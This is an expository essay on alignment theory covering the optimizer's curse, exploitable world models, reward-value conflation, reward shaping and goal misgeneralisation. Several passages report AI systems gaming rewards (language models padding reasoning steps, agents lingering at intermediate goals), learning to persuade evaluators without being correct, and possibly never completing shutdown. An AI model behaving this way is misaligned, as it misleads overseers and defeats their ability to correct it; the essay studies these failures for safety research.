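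Suppose every plan is worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, it overrates that plan by the highest error. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the average gap between the highest and lowest errors as 3.078 for 10 plans and 5.015 for 100. By symmetry, the highest error averages half of that gap, so the agent overrates its plan by about 1.54 on average when it compares 10 plans and 2.51 when it compares 100. This average keeps growing as the agent compares more plans, but more and more slowly. It can't exceed $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for $n$ plans, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and is about 6.4 for ten billion plans.

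Disappointment costs nothing when all the plans are equally good. When they differ, the agent may also choose the wrong one. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give results for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. (The original paper had put the disappointment at 0.22, because of an error in a simulation.)

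More searching can still be worthwhile. Suppose the plans' true values also vary, with the same standard deviation as the errors. The best-looking of 10 plans then has an average estimate of about 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For 100 plans, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8. The chosen plan falls further short of its estimate, but it is also a better plan.

Searching for the best plan does more harm when the agent understands some plans much less well than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introductory essay, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. Anyone who trusts that label and picks the box gets five fewer coins than the first box holds. An AI system's familiar plans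 are like the first box, and its novel plans are like the other nine. If the system's objective counts harm done while carrying out a plan, a novel plan may rank highest because the system's model of the world failed to predict some of that harm.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one believed beforehand. If true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, an estimate $V$ should become

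$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m).$$

For the dice, $\sigma$ is about 8.2. Someone who expected the boxes to hold about 45 coins, with $\tau=5$, would lower the estimate of 60 to about 49 and take the exact box. With $\tau=10$, they would lower it only to about 54 and still make the mistake. Another commenter on the essay objects that the right prior beliefs often aren't obvious. An agent with poor priors can follow the procedure correctly and still choose badly.

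### World models that reverse a ranking

The optimizer's curse concerns average error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks instead when a wrong world model can make an agent prefer the worse of two policies. A transition model $\mathcal T$ gives the probability of each next state after any action in any state. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ if the world follows $\mathcal T$. With the reward function held fixed, two transition models $\mathcal T$ and $\mathcal T'$ are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

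$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)>J_{\mathcal T}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi')>J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

The hospital's model meets this definition. A beats B 70 to 50 in reality, but B beats A 90 to 70 in the model.

The first theorem covers non-stationary policies, which can change how they choose actions over time. On the set of all such policies, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same value. The proof uses random mixtures of policies, as Skalse and colleagues did for reward functions.

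Stationary policies are harder. A policy's value changes in proportion to the rewards but not to the transition probabilities, because an error at one step also changes which states the agent reaches later. Skalse and colleagues' argument from slopes therefore doesn't apply here. The new proof relies on the fact that, under any fixed transition model, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. The behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

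When a set of policies contains an open set, any small policy change there that raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other produces a reversal, as with reward functions. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two values always rise together there. By rigidity, this agreement extends to all stationary policies, so the models rank them all in the same order.

Like its counterpart for rewards, this result also covers near-optimal policies. A world model that distinguishes between policies but ranks some of them incorrectly will put at least two near-optimal policies in the wrong order. The difference between them may be tiny, though, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent's first choice is bad.

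If the agent is limited to a suitable finite list of policies, a designer can always find a simplified proxy reward function that never reverses a true ranking of those policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that transition models have no such general guarantee, even after excluding cases where the future doesn't matter or where neither rewards nor actions depend on the state.

The counterexample has two states, each with one action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. The agent is equally likely to start in either state and has three policies. One always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and the third does so in only one state. Whatever the transitions between the states, the first policy gets the most reward, the second gets none and the third falls in between. All transition models therefore rank the policies identically, so none can provide a different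 but harmless ranking. This agent is in no danger of exploitation. The example refutes only the general claim that a harmless simplification always exists, and the paper leaves open whether some simple condition would guarantee one. A finite list doesn't ensure safety either, since the hospital's list had only two treatments.

### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

Because any reversal counts as exploitation, however small, the paper also defines a looser standard. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one model prefers the first by more than $\varepsilon$ and the other prefers the second by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, after any action in any state. No pair of policies is then $\varepsilon$-exploitable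 as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left side is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$,

$$H=\frac{2+\sqrt{0+400}}{2}=11,$$

so the discount factor $\gamma$ can be at most 10/11, or about 0.91.

The worst case shows where this limit comes from. An agent earns 1 for every step it spends in a good state. One action keeps it there, while the other has a 1% chance of moving it permanently to a state that earns nothing. The agent's model swaps the two actions, so the agent takes the risky one. With an effective horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the agent loses 1. With a horizon of 101, the safe action is worth 101 and the risky one 50.5, so the same 1% error reduces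 what the agent earns by half.

With $\varepsilon$ kept at 1, an agent would need a $\delta$ of one in ten thousand to plan 101 steps ahead and one in a million to plan 1,001 steps ahead. These requirements are so strict partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the total reward grows. If a designer accepts errors of up to a tenth of the largest possible total, a $\delta$ of one in ten thousand is enough for about 1,100 steps.

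The guarantee has a gap, because the definition counts a reversal only when the two policies' values differ clearly under both models. An agent might choose a policy because its predicted value is slightly higher, even though it is actually worse by more than $\varepsilon$. In the first calculation, each policy's predicted value can be off by at most 1, so an agent that maximises predicted value could lose up to 2.

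A developer also doesn't know $\delta$, since one of the two models is the real world. $\delta$ is a worst case over every state and action, and a model that has learned from data is least reliable where it has little data. If the model is completely wrong about even one state, $\delta$ is 1 and $H$ falls to $1+\varepsilon$, which is two steps when $\varepsilon$ is 1. Using the worst case is often too pessimistic. In one example with a horizon of 10, $\delta$ was 0.81 and the formula allowed for reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66.

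### Harm done in order to learn

An agent can correct a wrong model with more data, but it may have to do harm to get that data. Suppose treatment A is known to cure 70% of patients, and the hospital's system assigns a 30% probability to B curing 90% and a 70% probability to B curing 50%. There are 10,000 patients to treat, and giving B to 100 of them in a trial would show which figure is right. Giving everyone A cures 7,000. Running the trial and then using the better treatment cures 9,000 if B is good and 6,980 if it isn't, for an average of 7,586. An agent that maximises cures will run the trial, although this will probably mean about 20 fewer recoveries than giving everyone A. This harm involves no error of judgement, and a perfect objective wouldn't remove it. If the objective also counts consent, the system has a reason to ask the 100 patients first.

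Learning by trial is much more dangerous when a mistake is irreversible. As Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They also describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two actions and no evidence about which leads to permanently high reward and which to permanently low reward. Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees rely on trying everything, which works only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

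One proposal is that an agent should ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, but this isn't enough by itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. A later paper gives conditions under which an agent can do better. One condition is that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Under these conditions, both its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help approach zero.

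That may take a very long time. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With $n=10$, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step would take about four million times as many steps. The agent is also only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor, which is little use if people want it to find a cure that no doctor knows. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent can eventually surpass its mentor, but that result applies only to a finite world with a mentor who always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action.

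A more recent method, from *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses prior knowledge in place of a mentor. The agent must keep some kind of harm, such as damage from collisions, below a limit throughout training. It samples many possible models of the world that fit what it knows so far, and accepts a policy only if the policy stays within a stricter limit in all of them. As the agent collects data, the models become more alike, so it can choose more rewarding policies. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the original limit in every training episode and reaches a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. They also report safe and efficient learning in simulation and on real robots.

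The proof assumes that the agent starts with a model whose error has a known bound and at least one policy that is safe in every world within that bound. It may also require a huge number of sampled worlds, though Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. The limit applies to the expected cost of an episode. If a crash has a cost of 100 and the limit is 1, the agent may crash on average once every hundred episodes and still stay within the limit. For an irreversible disaster, designers would have to set the limit low enough to make even one very unlikely.

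### Misalignment or incompetence?

Under Hubinger's definitions, the hospital's system is intent aligned, because the best policy for its goal is the one people want. It fails at capability robustness, so its failure is one of incompetence. But the harm to the patients who stay ill still counts as intermediate misalignment in the broad sense, because it happens while an agent pursues the right aim.

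The label matters to the people who have to fix the system. If it chose B because of a false prediction, they should give it better data. If it chose B because it values the use of B for its own sake, better data will only help it use B more effectively. (Training can leave an agent with such a goal even when the developers specified the right one.)

We can't tell from a single choice whether a system has a wrong objective or a wrong model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function reverses the same ranking in the real world. The converse is false. If one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, whatever the state, no false belief about what happens next could make an agent prefer the second. Developers can learn more by giving the system the missing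 fact. If they show it that B cures only 50% and it switches to A, a false prediction is the more likely explanation, although a system with a different goal might switch to look well-intentioned.

The distinction becomes less useful when the objective refers to what people want. Suppose developers tell an agent to do whatever people would approve of if they understood the situation. The agent wrongly predicts that a town's residents would approve of forced vaccination on reflection, so it vaccinates them by force. By definition, its objective was right and its prediction was wrong, so this is incompetence, but the agent behaves just as one that cared too little about consent would. An objective worded this way can be perfect only because it leaves every hard question about human values to the world model, and calling the resulting mistakes incompetence doesn't make them easier to prevent.

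### Whether greater capability helps

A more capable agent will usually predict better, and as $\delta$ approaches zero the safe horizon grows without limit. It can also search more plans, but when errors are normally distributed, the optimizer's curse grows slowly with the number of plans. Going from 100 plans to ten billion raises the overestimate from about 2.5 standard deviations to 6.4, so an agent that also cut its errors by a factor of 2.6 would overestimate its chosen plan by no more than before.

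Other effects of capability are harder to offset. A capable agent can plan further ahead, which gives small errors more time to accumulate, and it can create situations for which nobody has data. People may also respond to its policy in ways that its model didn't predict. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economic policies based on past behaviour can fail once people adapt to them. In the Heaven or Hell problem, greater intelligence doesn't help unless the agent can find evidence before it acts.

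Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* disagree about whether a superintelligence would escape such problems. One commenter hopes it would judge its own uncertainty better than people do. Another replies that the universe will always be more complex than any model of it, and that a mind probably can't model itself completely. The second commenter is probably right that some error would remain, but the harm would depend on what the agent controlled. A system that makes a serious mistake in one of every ten decisions, each affecting 100 people, harms an average of 10 people per decision, while a system that makes one in every thousand decisions, each affecting a million people, harms an average of 1,000.

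An agent with the right goal has a reason to look for its own mistakes, since a false prediction could lead it to cure fewer people, whereas an agent with the wrong goal has no such reason to correct the goal. More capability should therefore help more when the fault lies in the predictions. But checking takes time and money, and an agent will spend them only where it suspects an error. If the hospital's system is certain that B cures 90% of patients, it will have no reason to run a trial.

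## When training turns means into ends

If the hospital's system valued treatment B for its own sake, B would have changed from a means to recovery into an end. Developers can cause this by rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. It can also happen when the reward function is exactly right, because training doesn't always produce an agent that pursues what the reward function measures.

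### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, the reward of a state is how good it is in itself, while its value also includes the rewards likely to follow. An hour in a dentist's chair has a low reward but a high value, because years without toothache may follow.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues study proxies that mix the two. They judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step. Let $\bar r$ be the best average that any policy can achieve, and $\pi^*$ the policy that achieves it. The value of a state $s$ is then

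$$V^*(s)=\lim_{\gamma\uparrow 1}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\bigl(r(s_t)-\bar r\bigr)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Bigr],$$

which measures how far an agent that starts in $s$ and follows the best policy will get ahead of that average or fall behind it. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if

$$c\,\hat r(s)+k=(1-\beta)\,r(s)+\beta\,V^*(s)$$

for every state, where $c$ is positive and $\beta$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants $c$ and $k$ only stretch and shift the scores, so they don't affect how the proxy ranks policies. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. When it is 1, the proxy treats a state's value as if it were the state's reward.

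### A small error with a large effect

Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, like an unpleasant course of treatment, and a terminal goal with a large reward, $M$. In the first two states, the agent can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Moving on from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and the agent returns to the common state one step later.

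Let $M$ be 100 and $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 points in every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step, the best possible average. Suppose a proxy gives the correct reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 5 instead of −1.

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
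|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the instrumental goal and stay there | 5 | −1 |

An agent that maximises this proxy goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves, which is the worst policy under the true reward. Under the proxy, the terminal goal is still worth 100 points per step and the instrumental goal only 5. But the agent can spend only about 1% of its time at the terminal goal, so pursuing it earns an average of about one point per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5.

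This proxy's degree of conflation is only about 6%. Anything above about 2% would lead to the same policy, while an agent with a lower degree of conflation would move on as it should. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal forever if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. For a conflation of 1%, their proof uses an $M$ above 90,000 and an $\varepsilon$ below 1/300. The theorem implies that no degree of conflation is slight enough to be safe in every environment, but not that slight conflation is disastrous in all of them.

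### How people's choices hide their reasons

Learning a reward function from people's choices can easily conflate reward with value. When Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, her choice reflects the effects she expects from the meal as well as how much she enjoys it.

In a common method, people compare pairs of short trajectories, and an algorithm looks for the reward function that best explains their choices. It assumes that a person prefers trajectory $h$ to trajectory $h'$ with probability

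$$\sigma\Bigl(\sum_t r(s_t)-\sum_t r(s'_t)\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. But people also consider where a trajectory leads. Marklund and colleagues therefore model the choice as

$$\sigma\Bigl(\sum_t r(s_t)+V^*(s_T)-\sum_t r(s'_t)-V^*(s'_{T'})\Bigr),$$

where $s_T$ and $s'_{T'}$ are the states in which the two trajectories end.

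Suppose a person compares two single steps from the same starting state. The reward for that state cancels out, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states that follow. The algorithm's formula has no term for value, so the algorithm attributes the whole difference to reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the data is unlimited and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant, which means the algorithm completely conflates reward with value.

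In the numerical example, the learned reward would be about 97 at the instrumental goal and 99 at the terminal goal, taking the common state as 0. Staying at the instrumental goal would earn 97 a step, while always moving on would earn about 1.9. With this kind of learning, the agent can get stuck at the instrumental goal even if the terminal goal isn't especially valuable. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, this happens whenever $M$ is above about 1.01.

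Asking people to choose more carefully wouldn't solve this problem, because their choices are already sensible and the mistake is in how the algorithm interprets them. Longer trajectories show more of the actual rewards, so the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. Marklund and colleagues expect that mixture to cause severe misalignment too.

### Where conflation does harm

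They identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. The agent can't visit high-reward states often, and it can often visit some states that have high value but rewards well below average. The example depends on the first property. If the agent could stay at the terminal goal, that state would also have the highest value, and even complete conflation would lead the agent there and keep it there.

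Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient faces something that triggers a compulsion, such as handwashing, and resists the compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer. Suppose developers learn a reward function from choices between transcripts of human therapists' sessions. The function would probably reward each short period of resistance, because these are steps towards a cure. But the AI therapist receives no more reward once a patient is cured and leaves, so it could score higher by encouraging one-minute periods of resistance for ever.

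The danger is greatest in work that ends when it succeeds, such as therapy or teaching. A system that helps people enjoy something lasting, such as friendship, would have less to gain by stopping at an intermediate step.

Some evidence comes from a 2018 video game study, cited by Marklund and colleagues, in which Ibarz and others trained agents on rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung. The same mechanism could affect shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down and the learned reward includes credit for steps towards shutdown, the agent can collect more reward by never completing the last step. This differs from instrumental convergence, in which staying on is useful for some other goal.

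Marklund and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. They have proved the theorem only for the three-state example. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards probably won't be an exact mixture of reward and value. A therapy company would also notice the endless short exercises and fix them, although the system might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

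### How to reward progress safely

Designers have good reason to reward progress, because an agent that gets no reward until it reaches its goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Adding such rewards is called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when designers can do this without changing which policy is best.

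*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of university slides on the paper of the same name, uses a bicycle example to illustrate the problem. The agent loses 1 point for every move except the last move into the goal, which earns 100. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 points for each earlier move towards the goal. A move forwards now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains a point every time it goes forwards and back. If it can do this for long enough, it will earn more than it would by reaching the goal. Something similar happened when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

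Ng and colleagues' solution is to assign every state a number, called its potential and written $\Phi(s)$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the designer adds

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. Over the first three steps, the added rewards come to

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr]+\gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr]+\gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\bigr]=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0).$$

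The potentials of $s_1$ and $s_2$ cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same happens over any number of steps $T$, which leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the original reward was perfect over policies, the shaped reward is too.

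In the bicycle example, where there is no discounting, the designer can make the potential rise by 3 with each of those moves towards the goal. A move forwards still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4. Going forwards and back therefore loses 2 overall, just as it did before the designer added anything. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

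The same method works in the three-state example. The designer can give the agent 6 points when it arrives at the instrumental goal and subtract 6 when it leaves, rather than rewarding every step there. This encourages the agent to reach the goal without letting it collect the bonus repeatedly. Staying there still earns −1 a step in the long run, and always moving on still earns 0.97.

Klassen points out that learning becomes easy if the potential $\Phi$ equals the value function, because the agent can then tell from the immediate reward whether it has made a good move. Rewarding the agent only for changes in value is therefore helpful, even though rewarding it for being in a valuable state is harmful.

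The guarantee requires the potentials to cancel. If a task can end in several states, those states must all have the same potential, or the agent will have a reason to prefer some endings to others. Marklund and colleagues also cite Knox and others (2024) on a learned reward that measures how good each action is compared with the best one available. An exact version would leave the best policy unchanged, but agents did badly in experiments when the learned version was approximate.

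### Partial credit for language models

Developers face the same choice when they train a language model to solve problems in several steps. They can reward only the final answer or use a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using the fraction of valid reasoning steps as a potential, so that the model gets credit for progress while the best policy still maximises correct answers. This works only if the credit cancels once the answer is complete. Otherwise, training rewards the model for padding its reasoning with easy steps.

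Several teams have seen models do this. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average score of the steps made up 40% of the reward, and the models learned to split simple operations into unnecessary steps, which raised the proportion of correct ones. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques kept repeating the same ones, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.3 to discourage models from repeating early steps for partial credit.

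Summing the scores for all the steps seems to be a major cause. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that reward hacking becomes much less common when developers use the lowest score among the remaining steps instead. An extra easy step then adds no reward, because the total depends on the weakest step. But this rule doesn't remove every problem. *Stop Summation* (2025), which proposed it, describes models that put all their reasoning into a single step, and a training run with doubled process rewards in which accuracy suddenly collapsed.

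### The right reward and the wrong goal

In all these cases, the reward function rewarded the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can learn to treat a means as an end even when the reward function is correct. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

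One of their experiments used a maze containing keys and chests. The agent collected keys by walking up to them, and each key could open only one chest. Only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key and opened chests along the way did very well. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

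The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it left the remaining chests unopened and tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests.

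*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result in a game where agents earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught them. Shields gave protection but no points. One agent trained only on short games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. Agents that trained on longer games didn't have this problem.

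Continuing to train the agent with the right reward may correct its goal, but not necessarily in time. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for felling trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As its skill improved, it cut down nearly the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent destroyed the forest permanently, even though its reward was correct throughout.

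### Newer evidence

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's whole training history affects its goals. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different target. Afterwards, they put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first.

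The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though training had never rewarded them for choosing between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents also kept some of their attraction to features of the first target after the second stage, even when those features no longer earned a reward. Reversing the order of the stages sometimes changed an agent's final preferences a great deal. These were small agents in simple mazes, but the result matters for language models because developers train them in several stages too.

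Shah and colleagues found an early example in a language model called Gopher. They gave it ten sample problems in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had learned to ask a question first, although asking is useful only when something is unknown.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links goal misgeneralisation to emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow subject makes a language model behave badly in many others. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on harmful advice and examples of reward hacking. This is good evidence that training can affect far more than its examples cover, but weaker evidence that a perfect objective would produce the wrong goal, because much of this training encouraged bad behaviour.

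Researchers also can't always tell whether a language model's objective or its learning was at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. It classifies this as a badly specified goal, since the feedback rewarded persuasive mistakes. But even if the evaluators had never been wrong, the systems might still have learned to persuade rather than to answer correctly, because both would have earned the same reward.

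### The objective satisfaction assumption

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that people in machine learning often overlook this gap. It gives the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" to the belief that training produces a model that really does optimise its specified objective. The paper measures how far a trained model falls short of the best possible one and divides the shortfall into three parts:

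$$\text{shortfall}=\text{approximation error}+\text{estimation error}+\text{optimisation error}.$$

Suppose a hospital trains a model to diagnose patients. The best possible rule would misdiagnose 2% of future patients, and the best rule that the model is large enough to represent would misdiagnose 3%. The rule that best fits the hospital's limited records would misdiagnose 6% of future patients. Training stops before it finds that rule and produces one that misdiagnoses 7%. The approximation error is then 1 percentage point, the estimation error is 3 and the optimisation error is 1. (The paper treats all three as never negative, but stopping early can sometimes help a model by preventing it from learning quirks of its records. The total shortfall still can't be negative.)

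The estimation error matters most here because it comes from a limited set of examples, in which an irrelevant feature may always appear together with a relevant one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* mentions a model that learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them. Training also favours simple patterns, which can make such shortcuts more likely. In effect, the model learns from an objective that covers only the situations in its training data, even if the developers' intended objective covers every situation.

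The claim that no realistic model satisfies its objective exactly is convincing, but it doesn't by itself show that a system will have a different goal. A diagnostic model that makes scattered mistakes isn't pursuing some other goal. That conclusion also requires evidence like the keys experiment, where the agent's mistakes all pointed in the same direction.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further and argues that developers need a firm limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose systems, for example by stopping training early. It relies on results showing that, when a proxy differs from the true goal, the outcome of strong optimisation depends on whether extremely large errors in the proxy are more common than extremely good results by the true goal. If they are, more optimisation can make things worse. The paper argues that this is likely for general-purpose systems because their proxies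 leave so much unspecified. But it acknowledges that nobody can measure these errors without knowing the true goal, so its warning rests on a judgement of plausibility rather than an estimate of the risk.

### Why good behaviour doesn't reveal the goal

Suppose developers think an agent is equally likely to have either of two goals. It may want people to flourish, or it may want them to have money, which usually helps them to flourish. By Bayes' rule, the odds after watching the agent are

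$$\frac{P(\text{flourishing}\mid\text{behaviour})}{P(\text{money}\mid\text{behaviour})}=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{flourishing})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{money})}\times\frac{P(\text{flourishing})}{P(\text{money})}.$$

If both goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds stay even. More examples of good behaviour from these situations won't help the developers tell the goals apart. They need a situation in which the goals conflict, such as one where a person would be happier in a job that pays less.

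*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found this pattern in experiments with simple games, including a version of keys and chests. Almost all the agents did well on levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal favoured the same behaviour, but some pursued the proxy on levels where the goals conflicted.

Adding a few such situations to training can help a great deal. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on a game, CoinRun, in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. Even when the coin has been moved, though, an agent may often get it without looking for it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent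 got it in 55.5%, and the trained agent often ran straight past it.

The researchers could fix CoinRun because they knew which two goals to separate. A system trained to promote flourishing might instead have learned to value money, health, approval, or something its developers never thought of. Developers can only create conflicts between flourishing and the alternatives they can name.

Perfect feedback doesn't solve this problem either. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about things its developers can't observe directly. The developers want it to report what it believes, but it might learn to give whatever answer they would judge to be true. The two policies produce the same answers unless the developers are wrong, for example because a sensor has broken without their knowledge. Friedl and colleagues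 prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

The theorem means developers can't be certain that training will succeed, but it still might. The theorem applies to methods that don't favour one fully capable agent over another, and a real training process might happen to favour honest ones. Still, developers can't tell whether an agent is honest from answers that a dishonest one would also give. Process reward models, which score each step of an agent's work, may not be enough either. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), most of the evidence for them comes from mathematical reasoning and doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

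Developers could try to find the goal inside the system instead. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that there is anything definite to find. The researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other models to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These models failed. The paper argues that networks can achieve the same goal in so many different ways that goals leave no recognisable trace in the weights. The experiment used only very simple networks and examined only their raw weights, so it doesn't rule out methods that study what a large model does internally as it works. But it is a reason to doubt that developers will find a goal stored in one place where they can read it.

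## The case against giving an agent one terminal objective

Developers can't define human flourishing exactly, and they can't easily check that a trained system pursues it. Some researchers conclude that searching for a perfect final goal is a mistake. They would shape how an agent acts, reward its actions instead of its results, or make it care only about accepting correction. Others would keep using flawed proxies but change them or stop using them when things go wrong.

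### Doing mathematics mathematically

The Gradient's essay on virtue-ethical agency argues that rational people don't have final goals, but instead take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, that have their own standards of good work.

The essay's main example is research mathematics, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. A good piece of mathematics may solve a problem or make a proof clearer, but it also builds on earlier good work and leads to more. A mathematician who wants her field to flourish tries to influence its future by doing good mathematics, rather than by bribing journal editors or slandering the critics of a promising theory. Other mathematicians then decide whether to build on her work. Her theorem is good in itself and also a means to more good mathematics, so she doesn't need to sort her work into ends and means. The essay calls this way of deciding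 "eudaimonic rationality" and sums it up as "promote x x-ingly".

An agent that reasoned like this would have a reason to avoid intermediate misalignment, because fraud and threats are not ways of doing mathematics. But the approach works only if good work usually leads to more good work. The essay gives an exception, in which a billionaire promises 100 billion dollars for mathematics research if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand.

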